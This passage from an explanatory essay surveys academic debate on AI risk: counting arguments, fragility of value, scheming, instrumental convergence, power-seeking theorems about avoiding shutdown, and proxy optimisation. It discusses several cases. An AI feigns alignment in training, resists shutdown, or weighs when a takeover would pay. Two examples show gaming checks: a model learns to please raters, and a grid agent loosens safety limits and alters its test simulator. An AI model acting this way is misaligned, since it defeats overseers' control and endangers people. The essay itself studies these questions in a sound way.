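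The defender seems right that a superintelligence will not be friendly to people by luck. But training puts in a great deal of specific information about people, so measures that ignore this information are not the relevant ones. The defender more or less grants this, and gives some figures only as an illustration. The chance that a random superintelligent network is friendly starts at 1 in 10^9999. It rises to around 20% if developers build the system on a model pre-trained in the usual way, and to perhaps 50% after further training. Only the first of these figures comes from counting possible networks, and the other two depend on facts about training.

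### Ten details, and a thousand

If a goal consists of ten yes-or-no details, and people survive only if all ten are right, then only one of the 2^10 = 1,024 possible goals is safe. A goal picked at random, with each equally likely, has a 1 in 1,024 chance of being the safe one. But if training gets each detail right 99% of the time, independently of the others, the chance of getting all ten right is 0.99^10, or about 90%, even though there are still 1,024 possible goals and only one is safe.

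With 1,000 details, however, the same accuracy gives a 0.99^1000, or about 0.004%, chance of getting them all right. To get back to 90%, training would have to get each detail right 99.99% of the time.

| Details that must all be right | Chance of getting each one right | Chance of getting all of them right |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50% (an even pick) | 1 in 1,024 |
| 10 | 99% | about 90% |
| 1,000 | 50% (an even pick) | about 1 in 10^301 |
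| 1,000 | 99% | about 0.004% |
| 1,000 | 99.99% | about 90% |

Pessimists don't need to assume that training picks evenly from the possible superintelligences, so the observation that training is not a random draw does not by itself refute them. They do assume that human values have many details, that every detail is indispensable, that training gets each one right or wrong separately, and that training is not extremely accurate. The idea that every detail is indispensable is called the fragility of value. *IABIED Book Review* quotes an older essay that imagines an agent that has all human values except the value of conscious experience and that goes on making real discoveries with nobody there to enjoy them.

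Optimists reject at least one of these assumptions. Good behaviour may come as a package, in which case the details are not separate. A system that had a 99% chance of learning what people mean by decency, and got all thousand details right if it did, would have a 99% chance of a safe goal. *What about the experimental result suggesting good behaviors correlate?*, another of the book's supplements, discusses some experimental support for this in current models. Yudkowsky and Soares take the result as evidence that weak AIs may be more useful than they had expected, but they doubt that what the models have learned to treat as goodness is actually goodness. It might put too much weight on social consensus and too little on uncomfortable truths. If a superintelligence pushed the world hard in that direction, they doubt the result would be good.

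Perhaps not every detail has to be right, either. At 99% accuracy, an average of ten details in a thousand will be wrong, and the chance that more than twenty are wrong is well under 1%. If people could survive twenty mistakes, the same figures that gave 0.004% would make survival almost certain.

A superintelligence that had every human value except novelty would create a monotonous future, but people could still be alive in it. Human survival might depend on rather few details of a system's values, even if a future worth having may well depend on many. Pessimists answer that a system with no use for people would not go out of its way to spare them. That may be true, but it is a claim about how much the system wants and what it would do to get it, and we can't learn either by counting possible goals.

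### Would the same count show that networks cannot learn?

In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Belrose and Pope (2024) try to discredit this kind of reasoning by using it to reach a conclusion everybody knows is false. They are answering a report by Joseph Carlsmith about scheming, in which an AI system pretends to share its makers' aims while planning to pursue its own. Carlsmith argued that a schemer can have almost any long-range goal and still do well in training, whereas a non-schemer needs a fairly specific one, so in that sense there are "more" schemers for training to find.

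Their parody is about learning. A network must learn something fairly specific to do well on examples it has not seen, whereas one that merely memorises its training examples can do anything on new ones. Memorisers therefore far outnumber networks that generalise, and by the parody's reasoning, training should nearly always produce a memoriser. Many researchers expected something like this before the recent success of large networks, and a popular textbook from 2006 illustrates the worry with polynomials.

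The points (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 3) lie on the straight line y = x. They also lie on the curve y = x + c(x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3) for any number c, because the added part is zero at all three points. At x = 4 the line gives 4, and the curve gives 4 + 6c, which is 10 if c is 1 and −596 if c is −100. There are infinitely many possible values of c, and only c = 0 gives the line. If we judged only by counting curves, we would expect anyone who fits a curve to some points to get the next one badly wrong.

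Belrose and Pope add the case of a real network that learned to add four-digit numbers. There are 100 million pairs of numbers and 19,999 possible sums, which makes about 10^430,100,828 possible tables of answers. About 10^430,096,561 of these tables get all 992 problems in the training set right, and nearly all of those give gibberish on every other problem. Networks nevertheless learn to add numbers they have not seen. Tom Goldstein and colleagues showed that bad networks can also exist by deliberately making some that were nearly perfect on their training examples but no better than chance on new ones. The weights of these networks were often very similar to those of the good networks that ordinary training finds.

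Belrose and Pope blame the principle of indifference, which tells people to treat outcomes as equally likely when they have no reason to favour any. They say it works for dice only because people design dice to make it work. Somebody who applied it to the angles at which a die can land would expect dice to end up balanced on their corners. They reject the principle altogether and conclude that the chance of scheming arising spontaneously is perhaps 0.1% or less.

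The parody is effective against a simple counting argument, but it doesn't support the figure of 0.1%, because refuting an argument for scheming leaves the chance of scheming unknown. A low figure requires evidence that training avoids schemers, and the paper covers this only briefly. For example, it notes that networks tend to learn functions whose output changes little when the input changes slightly, whereas a schemer has to change its behaviour sharply when it notices a subtle sign that it can get away with misbehaving. This is suggestive, but it isn't enough to justify a probability of one in a thousand.

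Gyges draws a different parallel, with creationists who calculate the odds against a working protein coming together by chance and compare it to a tornado assembling a Boeing 747. (*IABIED Book Review*, setting out the pessimists' case, uses the shuffled parts of a 747 to make the same point about human values.) Gyges says the creationists' calculation is like proving that nobody can live a mile away because nobody has legs a mile long. Evolution proceeds in steps and keeps what works, and things that work tend to resemble other things that work. The proteins for seeing red and green, for instance, are about 96% similar. Similarly, AI developers start with human writing and earlier models that they can study.

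Gyges concedes that this goes very wrong if researchers badly misjudge how large a step they have taken, or how well they understand what they already have. This is a big concession, since Yudkowsky and Soares expect researchers to make such mistakes. Gyges also holds that the counting intuition has always been the core of their position, while Barnett and colleagues think the book rests mainly on its analogy with evolution. The barn example suggests that the two are hard to separate. Yudkowsky and Soares use evolution to argue that training can hit its target for the wrong reasons, and the count to argue that there are a great many wrong reasons.

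### Simplicity, and what it favours

One reason networks do not simply memorise is that training sets weights, and many different settings of the weights produce the same table of answers. The count should therefore be of settings, not tables. In the discussion of Belrose and Pope's essay, Steven Byrnes relays Evan Hubinger's point that a simple specification leaves spare bits that can take any value. In a memory of 100 bits, a program 20 bits long leaves 80 bits free, so it appears in 2^80 settings. A program 60 bits long appears in only 2^40. If every setting is equally likely to be picked, the short program is 2^40 times as likely as the long one, or about a trillion times.

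*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) cites a proof of something similar for one family of real networks, wide feedforward networks, in which signals run in only one direction. Functions that a much narrower network could also compute take up a disproportionately large part of the space of possible weights. Nobody yet knows whether this amounts to a preference for all short programs, or what it means for the training methods that developers use.

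So a count over weights can predict that networks will learn to add. It also gives the pessimists a better argument than their original one, because the simplest pattern that fits the training data need not be the one the developers had in mind. *IABIED Book Review* applies this to human evolution, since avoiding pain and hunger is a much simpler aim than spreading one's genes. The same idea could explain why the system in CoinRun ran to the end of the level. But a participant in the discussion of Belrose and Pope's essay notes that the CoinRun researchers fixed the problem by moving the coin in only a couple of percent of the training games. The system learned to go for the coin, even though astronomically many strange rules would also have fitted those games.

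More varied examples will not help if the scores themselves are wrong. Suppose people rate a model's answers to 1,000 questions, and on 50 of them they prefer a confident mistake because they cannot tell it is wrong. The rule "give the answer that people will like" fits all 1,000 ratings and is no more complicated than "give the true answer", which fits only 950. A network that is good at finding patterns will learn to please the raters, and will do so reliably on questions it has never seen. Karpathy's remark about approval describes a mild case of this. Evidence that networks generalise well is not reassuring here, because they generalise the pattern in the scores, including its flaws.

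Belrose and Pope offer a partial answer, using the example of a frog that snaps at flies, or perhaps at small black dots, which in its world are usually flies. The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued that natural selection cannot favour one over the other. Belrose and Pope think there is nothing further to decide about what the frog is snapping at, because it behaves properly in every situation it is likely to meet. That is a reasonable view of frogs, but the difference would matter if someone started flicking lead shot across the pond. A superintelligence would probably meet many situations that its training had not covered, including some it created itself.

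*Superintelligence's goals are likely to be random* goes further and defends something close to a true random draw. People can make a farm dog more capable and, if necessary, more loyal. With a sufficiently intelligent AI, the essay argues, developers can reward only capability, because the system will do what earns reward whatever its final goal is. Byrnes similarly argues that a system that wanted to make as much of the universe as possible black would give all the right answers in training, because that would give it the best chance of pursuing its goal later. On this argument, every goal fits the training data, so neither more data nor better scores would tell the goals apart. Byrnes adds that counting arguments are negligible evidence of doom if there are other reasons to rule out this sort of scheming.

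This last concession narrows the dispute. The argument applies to a system that already understands its situation, plans far ahead and has some final goal, but it does not explain how the system acquired that goal. If the system's dispositions formed while it was still too weak to pretend, training could influence them at that stage, and they need not be random by the time it can deceive anyone.

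Belrose and Pope also doubt that a network would contain what Carlsmith calls a "goal slot", a separate place for a goal that could hold one thing as easily as another, because specialised habits are easier to learn than machinery that would serve any goal. They imagine a hospital system that generates many plans for an operation and picks the one that a trained classifier rates least likely to end in a lawsuit. A harder search would lead it to odd plans that happen to fool the classifier, such as one in which the staff clean the operating room for ever and never operate. It would not lead the system to blackmail the hospital into cancelling all surgery. If they are right, there is no slot that a randomly drawn goal could fill. But their example is a system with one narrow job, and it is less clear that a system able to run a company for years would manage without something like a goal that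 it could apply to new problems.

It is also unclear what "simple" means for a goal. *Solomonoff induction* (2026) discusses a theory of prediction that gives more weight to hypotheses with shorter descriptions, and notes that every prediction method favours what is simple in some language. The claim that training favours simple goals therefore means little until we know which goals are simple for a trained network. Helping people is complicated to describe from scratch, but it might have a short description in a network already trained on most of what people have written. The paper recommends finding out what assumptions a learning method builds in, since none is justified in advance.

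Developers may be able to change which solutions are simple. *Patterning* (2026) describes how to choose training data that makes an unwanted solution more complicated and a wanted one relatively easier to find. It draws on new theory about when reinforcement learning favours misaligned behaviour. The paper demonstrates the principle only in a very simple setting, where a network learns to check whether brackets balance.

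### Goals that are nearly right

Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, prove that in some conditions one error in an AI system's goal is enough for disaster. Their example is a railway junction with two trains and two switches. People give a score of 0.9 to both trains going straight, 0.7 and 0.4 to the two outcomes in which only one turns, and 0 to both turning, which causes a crash. An AI system that agrees with them about the first three outcomes but gives the crash a score of 1.0 will, if it is powerful enough, cause the crash. The theorem covers any finite set of outcomes, provided people consider none of them perfect. If developers test an AI system's goal and tolerate disagreement about even one outcome, at least one catastrophic goal can pass.

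This claim is about some goals and doesn't establish how likely they are. If the error is equally likely to affect any of the four outcomes, and the mistaken score is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1, the system ranks the crash highest only when the error falls on the crash (one chance in four) and the mistaken score is above 0.9 (one chance in ten), which gives one chance in forty. Different assumptions about how likely each error is would give a different figure. Cross and colleagues also find that the more outcomes people would regard as perfect, the more error the test can safely allow.

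*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) grants that a system's goals will go astray to some degree in unfamiliar situations, and that developers may find this hard to detect. But it holds that there is still no argument that the goals would go so far astray that people lost power altogether. Counting the possible wrong goals cannot provide that argument, because the count includes goals that are only slightly off as well as goals that have no place for people. Pessimists therefore also need a reason to think that systems with very different wrong goals would treat people in much the same way.

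## Whether most goal-seeking systems would seek power over people

Instrumental convergence would be a reason to expect almost any superintelligence to be dangerous. If nearly every goal gives a system a use for power, and people hold some of that power or could get in the way, it hardly matters whether the system wants theorems, paperclips or perfect conversation partners. The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow points out in *Instrumental Divergence* that Bostrom counsels humility about what a superintelligence would want, but not about the means it would use. If Bostrom is right, people could know almost nothing about what kind of superintelligence was coming and still know roughly how it would treat them.

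### What Bostrom claimed

In his 2012 paper, Bostrom called an instrumental value convergent if attaining it would raise an agent's chances of success "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations". He inferred that many intelligent agents would probably pursue such values. He named five: staying in existence, keeping one's current final goals, becoming more intelligent, improving one's technology and gaining resources. Tarsney (2025) points out in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* that most of these are ways of having more power, though Bostrom did not list power itself.

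A system whose goal is to calculate the decimals of pi, for example, will calculate more of them if it is still running next year, still has that goal, and has more computers. Bostrom expected such a system to cooperate with people only as long as cooperation produced more decimals.

Bostrom's thesis covered a very wide range of goals from the beginning, but he also made exceptions for some circumstances. Later summaries often leave these out. Software that can copy itself need not preserve any one copy. An agent might deliberately change its own final goals, for instance so that others can trust it to keep a bargain. An agent with reliable advisers might not need to be clever. Gathering resources may not be worthwhile for an agent that has no easy way to do it or that faces rivals of similar strength. Bostrom's boldest predictions, such as endless expansion into space, are about a superintelligence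 with no serious rival.

### Useful, wanted, and wanted at any price

David Thorstad, the philosopher who wrote *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects that Bostrom moves in one sentence from what would help with a goal to what an agent would do. He separates three claims, each stronger than the one before:

- **Goal Realization:** some things, such as power, would make success more likely for many goals in many situations.
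- **Goal Pursuit:** many intelligent agents would probably pursue those things.
- **Catastrophic Goal Pursuit:** many would probably pursue them so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently and catastrophically lose power.

Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, and he hopes his employer will pay him every month. But he would not rob a bank, even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. The case for fearing AI needs Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, the claim that AI systems would pursue goals such as power to a catastrophic degree. Most defences of instrumental convergence argue only that power is useful.

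The example depends on Thorstad having several goals that limit one another. A system that wanted only money would rob the bank. Whether a system would seek power over people therefore depends on what else it cares about, and how much, and this differs between kinds of system.

Thorstad shows that ordinary misalignment is not enough for Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, using the example of a system that slightly overvalues people drinking green tea. He describes two conditions that would be enough. In "catastrophic underweighting", the system assigns much less disvalue than it should to some ways of disempowering people. In "rapid swamping", the system may assign considerable disvalue to disempowering people, but it values something else so much that an achievable amount of it outweighs the harm. This could happen even if the system gave disempowerment a normal amount of disvalue, as long as the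 value it placed on the other thing kept growing as it got more of it.

Thorstad doubts that training would produce either condition. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist, has imagined a superintelligence that is told to cure cancer as fast as possible and gives everyone alive tumours so that it can test drugs on them. Thorstad put this plan to GPT-4o, a model that OpenAI released in 2024, and it rejected the plan for the right moral reasons. This is weak evidence, partly because GPT-4o is now an old model and Thorstad himself described it as far from the best. It was also answering a question, not running a cancer programme, and its reply does not show that a system would pursue what it understands people to want, which Yudkowsky and Soares doubt.

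His argument from the record of misbehaviour in training is better. He argues that mistakes like the shield collector's should become rarer as training covers more situations, and that no known example comes close to what Catastrophic Goal Pursuit requires. The examples he cites, such as an agent that hoarded keys and ignored the chests they opened, do fall far short of it, but agents this simple could not have disempowered anyone, whatever they had learned.

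### Two times in three

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) is the best-known attempt to replace the informal argument with a proof. It uses a Markov decision process, a simplified world with a limited number of states, each of which carries a reward. In each state the agent chooses an action, which takes it to another state. A policy fixes what the agent does in each state, and an optimal policy is one that earns the most reward over time. Turner and colleagues keep the world fixed, vary the rewards, and ask what optimal policies have in common, whereas the usual question is which policy suits a given set of rewards.

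Suppose an agent can either let its developers switch it off permanently or stay on and settle in one of two states, A or B. It cares only about where it ends up. The rewards for off, A and B are 10, 5 and 0, in some order. Off has the highest reward in two of the six possible orders, so the agent does best by staying on in the other four.

If each of the three outcomes is equally likely to be the agent's favourite, it prefers to stay on two times in three. With n outcomes available while it is on, it prefers to stay on n times in n + 1, because being off is only one of the n + 1 outcomes. That is 90% for nine outcomes and 99.9% for 999.

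The proof works by swapping rewards. If a set of rewards makes off the best outcome, exchanging the reward for off with the reward for A makes staying on best. Every set that favours shutdown therefore has a partner that opposes it, and no two of them share a partner, so the sets that favour shutdown can never be in the majority. Turner and colleagues call all the rearrangements of one set of rewards its orbit. When they write that "most" reward functions favour something, they mean that in every orbit, at least as many members favour it as oppose it. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) makes this more exact. If there are n suitable swaps that never produce the same result twice, the ratio is at least n to one. In the small case, off can swap with A or with B, which gives two to one in favour of staying on.

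Turner and colleagues also define power, as the average, over many possible reward functions, of how well an agent could do from where it is:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × average of [V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

V* is the most reward the agent can collect starting from state s, and R(s) is the reward for s itself. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent is already in s and has no control over that reward. The number γ, between 0 and 1, is how much the agent values later rewards compared with earlier ones, and the fraction in front keeps the total from growing without limit. If every reward is a random number between 0 and 1, permanent shutdown has a power of 1/2, the average of one such number. A state from which the agent can choose freely between two places to stay has a power of 2/3, the average of the larger of two such numbers.

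Power in this sense means having choices, and it is not true by definition that agents seek it. In one of the paper's examples, one road leads to a junction from which the agent can reach three final outcomes, and another leads straight to two of them. The agent has more power at the junction (3/4 against 2/3), but with random rewards it takes the road there only one time in three, when its favourite outcome is the one the direct road doesn't reach. Otherwise it takes the direct road, because going through the junction would be a detour.

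An agent's tendency to stay on also depends on how much it cares about later outcomes. When γ is zero, it cares only about the next state. If such an agent in the small case had to walk down a corridor to reach A or B, it would ignore the rewards at A and B and compare the reward for being off with the reward for standing in the corridor. The odds that it would prefer to stay on would then be even.

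The theorem assumes an agent that behaves optimally and sees the whole state of a finite world. More importantly, it counts every rearrangement of the rewards equally. As with counts of possible minds, this count gives a probability only once someone decides how likely each rearrangement is. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that some rearrangements may be likelier than others and that designers usually try to specify a good reward function. They also caution that they have not proved that a superintelligence would seek power, and that nobody yet understands formally when an agent that seeks power in their sense would take it away from others.

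Turner and Tadepalli drop the assumption that the system behaves optimally. They require only that its decision procedure be "retargetable", which roughly means that changing its settings can redirect it from one outcome to several others. Suppose a player in the video game Pac-Man has only one setting, a number from one to six. The player is retargetable if it walks into a ghost on a one and escapes on any other number, even though that is a foolish way to play, but not if it walks into the ghost whatever the number. Turner and Tadepalli suspect that training methods will become more retargetable as they become more useful, because customers want systems that can take on many jobs. But, as they note, a trained network need not pursue its reward, so a theorem about varying the rewards may be weaker evidence than it seems about the goals of trained systems.

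### Sheep, and an old lady

Thorstad raises three objections to using the theorem as an argument for catastrophe. First, avoiding shutdown is not the same as disempowering humanity. If a system were already trying to take over, its resistance to shutdown would explain why people could not easily stop it, but not why it was trying. An agent that keeps its options open could use them for something else, such as saving whales. Second, Turner and colleagues conjecture that optimal agents would gather resources at the expense of others, but they do not prove it. Third, Thorstad cites Gallow's finding that an agent with random desires would lean towards keeping its options open, but that disempowering people might close some of those options by leaving fewer agents to deal with.

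*The Veto Variable* (2026) tries to answer Gallow without assuming anything about how goals are distributed. It treats people's power to override a system as a disadvantage to that system, whatever its goals. But it concedes that knowing the direction of this effect without its size gives "an incentive, not a prediction", which is very close to Thorstad's complaint about Bostrom.

His next objection is a thought experiment he calls Dreamland. He replaces the single state of being off with a large network of states that the agent can move among freely but never leave. In each of them it does something harmless, such as counting sheep. Suppose Dreamland has 98 states and there are still only two outcomes outside it. By the same arithmetic that had the agent staying on two times in three, it now goes to Dreamland 98 times in 100. If that arithmetic were a good guide to how AI would behave, developers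 could make AI safe by telling it about Dreamland.

An obvious reply is that a sophisticated agent would see that the 98 ways of counting sheep are much alike and would value them about equally. Thorstad has some sympathy with this reply, but it relies on knowledge of the agent's goals and no longer gives equal weight to every rearrangement of values among outcomes. The example discredits the exact ratios more than the general idea, because a system with unfinished work has a reason to stay on however many states the world is divided into.

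Thorstad's last objection is that we can't learn anything about an agent from swapped rewards it doesn't have. The count of swapped rewards would be relevant only if the agent could easily have had them. He gives the example of choosing between helping an old lady across the street, which he values at 1, and robbing her, which he values at −100. If the values were swapped, he would rob her, but he could not easily have turned out that way. Adding blackmail and murder to his options would greatly increase the number of rearrangements that favour crime, but would hardly change the chance that he will commit a crime.

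That seems right, and it is a serious objection to reading "most reward functions" as "most systems that anyone will train". Thorstad goes further. He argues that even a superintelligence with an imperfect capacity for moral learning would reliably conclude that switching itself off is better than disempowering humanity. It might well conclude that, but according to the orthogonality thesis, it could still fail to act on the conclusion.

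### More power, or a different sort

Tarsney, also a philosopher, tries to find out how much of the thesis holds despite these objections. He imagines a "random agent", which always maximises expected utility (the average value of the possible results, weighted by how likely each is) and whose goals are unknown. He assumes that no outcome is favoured in advance, that no set of preferences is impossible, and that the agent isn't indifferent to everything. By his definition, an agent has more power when it can bring about a wider range of probabilities over outcomes.

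If position Y lets an agent bring about everything it could from position X, and something more, then an agent with random goals is more likely to choose Y than X. If the agent could do better from Y whatever its goals, it is practically certain to choose Y, and it will take at least some small risk to get there. Money, energy and computing power come close to giving this sort of advantage. Survival also fits, with a little idealisation, because a surviving agent could do nothing and get the same result as if it had been destroyed.

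So the thesis is partly true. But real choices nearly always open some possibilities and close others, and then it may be impossible to say which position has more power. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of positions by power would predict the choices of every random agent. His proof compares two positions in a case with ten possible outcomes. The first lets the agent rule out any one outcome, leaving the other nine equally likely. The second lets it make any one outcome three times as likely as each of the others. Which position is better depends on how many of the outcomes would satisfy the agent.

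| The agent's goals | Chance of a good outcome if it rules one out | Chance of a good outcome if it triples one |
|---|---|---|
| Content with nine outcomes, dreads the tenth | 100% | about 92% |
| Wants one outcome and no other | about 11% | 25% |

An agent that is easy to please wants to avoid the worst outcomes, while one that is hard to please wants to make the best outcomes more likely. An observer who doesn't know which kind of agent is choosing can't predict the choice, and calling it a choice for "power" doesn't help.

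The difficulty disappears for absolute power, which is the ability to bring about any outcome for certain. No position is better than that for any goal, and near-absolute power is almost as attractive. Tarsney therefore thinks that the thesis predicts a good deal about systems with a real chance of near-absolute power, unless they expect to do very well without it or would have to give up a great deal to pursue it. It predicts much less about systems in a crowded world like the present one, where even the most powerful individuals have no realistic chance of anything close to absolute power, and where those who seek power may have to give up other things, such as a quiet private life. The thesis could therefore predict a good deal about one system and much less about an identical system in different surroundings.

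Tarsney leaves some gaps in the argument. Power need not come at anyone's expense. If friends ordering a pizza will each accept any topping another suggests, every one of them has absolute power over the pizza. Agents compete for power when they want different things and will not give way. An agent might also have a strong aversion to seeking power. Tarsney suggests that if we know nothing about an agent, an aversion is no more likely than an attraction, so agents could still tend to seek power overall. But developers do know something about the systems they build. They can try to train such an aversion into a system, and some designs aim to leave out the troublesome goals altogether. Tarsney does not claim that the goals of real AI systems will be random or close to it.

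### Having fun tonight

How much power a system could use depends on its goal. *Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) contrasts open-ended goals, such as "maximise pleasure", which have no limit in time or space, with closed-ended ones, such as "have fun tonight". A system with the second goal would probably have little use for vast resources, because it would have only one night to use them.

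The distinction matters for an objection by the philosopher Nathaniel Sharadin. His *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* asks what it means for an action to "promote" a goal. On the account he favours, as Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung describe it, we can only say that one action promotes a goal better than another. He argues that seizing enormous power does not generally promote a goal better than acquiring a moderate amount. There may also be more direct ways to achieve a goal, and taking over the world has drawbacks.

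Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung answer that more power is nearly always better for an open-ended goal, and that developers have strong incentives to build systems with such goals. They add that seeking power would have few drawbacks for a system far superior to people. Even if it had a more direct way to reach its goal, a fast enough system could also seek power, just as many people exercise though they know that drinking water is more urgent. These replies are reasonable, but they defend the thesis only for systems with open-ended goals and overwhelming ability, not for most goals.

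A system with a closed-ended goal can still have a use for ever more resources. Bostrom imagines one whose goal is to make exactly 32 paperclips. After making them, it can use more resources to check the count again and again. Each check adds less certainty than the last, but the system will never stop if it values nothing else more and using the resources has no downside for it. The problem in this case is that the system pursues even the smallest increase in the chance that it has met its goal.

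Few things seize every opportunity to advance a goal. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, places goal-directed systems on a rough spectrum. It runs from a thermostat, through a better thermostat that also opens and closes the windows, to a system that buys research, influences the culture and builds a mining empire to keep a room at 68 degrees Fahrenheit. Between these extremes, Grace sees room for many systems that reliably achieve something without taking every opportunity to do so. For example, a system might make plans to increase Walmart's profits, and study the competition, without ever considering whether to manipulate everybody's brain, because its training gave it the habits of a shopkeeper.

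She also thinks that buyers may prefer such systems, much as employers often prefer staff who follow the rules to staff who pursue the company's success in ways nobody foresaw. Part of her case is out of date, because in one future she sketched, customers mostly wanted systems that turned an input into an output, whereas companies now sell agents that work on a job for days. But her main point still holds, because an agent can finish a long job without pursuing its goal as relentlessly as the 68-degree system does.

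Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung are less reassured by the possibility that a system might be a bundle of habits. They expect any very capable system to plan, even if its developers didn't build in a planner, because planning is such a flexible way to solve problems. A system that plans will identify power as useful. Training also selects habits for their usefulness, so some of them may be ways of gaining power. They cite Carlsmith's suggestion that many people would take control of humanity if they could do it securely. Thorstad thinks very few would, because most people find ruling the world unappealing. Observing how people behave can't settle this disagreement, because almost no one has had a secure opportunity to take control.

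Proponents of instrumental convergence have one argument that would hold even if the thesis failed. Suppose superintelligent aliens able to enslave or annihilate humanity were on their way to Earth, and every theory about what they wanted had proved worthless. Nobody would find that comforting. This is a good reason not to build a misaligned superintelligence that we do not understand. But the alarm here comes from not knowing what the aliens would do, whereas instrumental convergence is a prediction about what they would do.

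### When a takeover would pay

The considerations that Thorstad, Tarsney and the others raise fit into one rough calculation. Suppose that a system expects to gain G by taking control, compared with leaving people in charge, and to lose L if it tries and fails. It also counts D against the attempt because of what it would do to people. If its chance of success is p, the attempt is worth making when

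p × G > (1 − p) × L + D

or, rearranged, when p is greater than (L + D) / (G + L).

A system whose only goal is to keep a power grid running until Friday would gain very little from control, say 1, because people are already letting it run the grid. If it tried and failed, it would lose 100. Even with no scruples (D = 0), it would need a better than 99% chance of success to try. A system whose goal is to prove as many theorems as possible might gain 1,000,000 from control, so with the same loss from failure, one chance in 10,000 would be enough. If it also put a penalty of 2,000,000 on disempowering people, it would not try even if it were sure to win. But if control were worth 1,000,000,000 to it, the same penalty would deter it only when its chance of success was below about one in 500.

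The numbers are invented, but they show why few goals can be safe on one account of these systems and many on another. Open-ended goals make G large. Thorstad's underweighting occurs when D is too small, and his swamping occurs when G exceeds even a sizeable D. A strong optimiser takes whichever option the calculation favours, however slightly, while Grace's shopkeeper never does the calculation. The instrumental convergence thesis applies most strongly to a system that has open-ended goals, optimises hard, has only weak scruples to restrain it, and has a real chance of success.

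These features can also make up for one another, which matters especially for superintelligence. If a system were certain to win, L would drop out, and even the grid controller's small gain would justify the attempt, provided D was smaller still. Yudkowsky and Soares think a superintelligence would be almost certain to win. If they are right, a modest goal offers little protection, and whether the system tries depends on how hard it optimises and how much it minds what would happen to people.

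Killing everyone would be a separate decision from taking power, with different gains and losses. A system already in control would have little to fear from people, so by killing them it would gain mainly the land and energy they use.

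## Why maximising a fixed measure of outcomes is singled out as dangerous

How hard a system optimises affects whether it would seek power. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives a more general reason to think hard optimisation is dangerous. It proves that, under certain conditions, a sufficiently capable system that maximises almost any fixed measure of outcomes will do catastrophically badly by its builders' standards. The proof doesn't assume that the system seeks power. It is the most exact argument so far that the danger depends on the kind of system, and because its conditions are explicit, we can check which systems meet them.

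### Scoring results and scoring actions

An outcome-based objective, which Marklund and colleagues call "consequentialist", scores a system by the results it brings about. An action-based objective scores what the system does. Suppose developers want a system that repairs faulty software. With an action-based objective, they could score each line it writes by how closely it matches what a skilled programmer wrote. With an outcome-based objective, they could run the finished program and count how many tests it passes. A system trained on the first score learns to do what programmers already do. Training on the second can reward a repair no programmer would have thought of, but it can also reward the system for rewriting the tests instead of fixing the software.

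Outcome-based objectives are attractive because a developer could reward a system for curing cancer without knowing how to cure it. Marklund and colleagues think that the great promise of superintelligence depends on leaving the method to the system, and that the danger comes from this too.

Developers now use both types. Pre-training scores a model on predicting what a person wrote next, which is a form of imitation. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of language model theory, describes the later stages of training as a shift from reproducing patterns in data to optimising for human values.

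### The agent and its proxy

In the model, the true reward represents a designer's preferences by assigning each outcome a number between −1 and 1. These preferences are too complicated to write down, so the agent receives a proxy reward that approximates them. The designer fixes the proxy before the agent learns anything about its environment. The agent then learns exactly how the environment works and chooses the policy with the highest expected proxy reward.

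The proxy might be a few lines of code or a network fitted to people's choices. People also use proxies on each other, such as test scores to judge education and GDP to judge welfare (Neth, 2026, *Against Proxy Optimization*). A common mistake is to reward something that is only a means to what people want. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) describes a simple case in which even a slight confusion of means with ends leads to severe misalignment once an agent optimises the reward.

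To define catastrophe, Marklund and colleagues compare two ways of acting in ignorance. In the first, the agent knows nothing about the environment or about what people want. Their example is an untrained network controlling a humanoid robot, which falls over and lies there. This is useless, but it leaves the world much as it was. They call the best expected result of such a policy the "contemporary value".

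In the second case, the agent is fully competent, but its objective has nothing to do with human preferences. It might, for example, maximise the output of a random network that assigns scores to camera images. A superintelligent robot with this objective would do everything it could to produce the highest-scoring images, and the resulting world might look nothing like ours. The best expected result here is the "primordial value", which Marklund and colleagues expect to be close to zero and far below the contemporary value.

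A catastrophe here means an expected true reward below a threshold between these two values, so it need not involve anyone's death. The main example is a coding agent that maintains the software for an energy grid. Its proxy rewards it for having few outages and for passing simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which happen when a sensor reading crosses a safety limit, so the agent loosens the limits. It then alters the simulator so that the software still passes. The likely result is an enormous blackout. The designers could correct this flaw in the proxy once they knew about it, but they could not list every such flaw in advance.

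The same three researchers later became dissatisfied with the primordial value because it relies on a guess about what an agent with an arbitrary goal would achieve. In *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) they replace it with the value of a very simple random sequence of states unrelated to what people want. Their example is the video game Minecraft, where a player might spend a long time building a city in a world of a billion cells, each with 440 possible contents. Refilling every cell at random would destroy the city. That would be terrible for the player, but a city designed by an enemy who knew the player was terrified of spiders would be worse.

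The new scale measures how much of the good in the present world the agent destroys. If the outcome without the agent is worth 100 and the random world is worth 0, an outcome worth 40 is a catastrophe of degree 0.6. On Earth, a catastrophe of degree 1 would presumably leave nobody alive, since a random arrangement of matter contains no people, but much smaller losses can also count as catastrophes.

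### How many bits a safe objective needs

The main theorem gives the minimum amount of information about human preferences that the proxy must carry if the agent's expected result is to reach the threshold:

bits needed ≥ D / A

A is the chance that a capable agent aiming for one particular outcome could bring it about, averaged over the environments it might face. (If the chance differs between outcomes, A is the highest.) D depends on how far the threshold is above the result of maximising an arbitrary objective:

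D = T × log₂(T / B) + (1 − T) × log₂((1 − T) / (1 − B))

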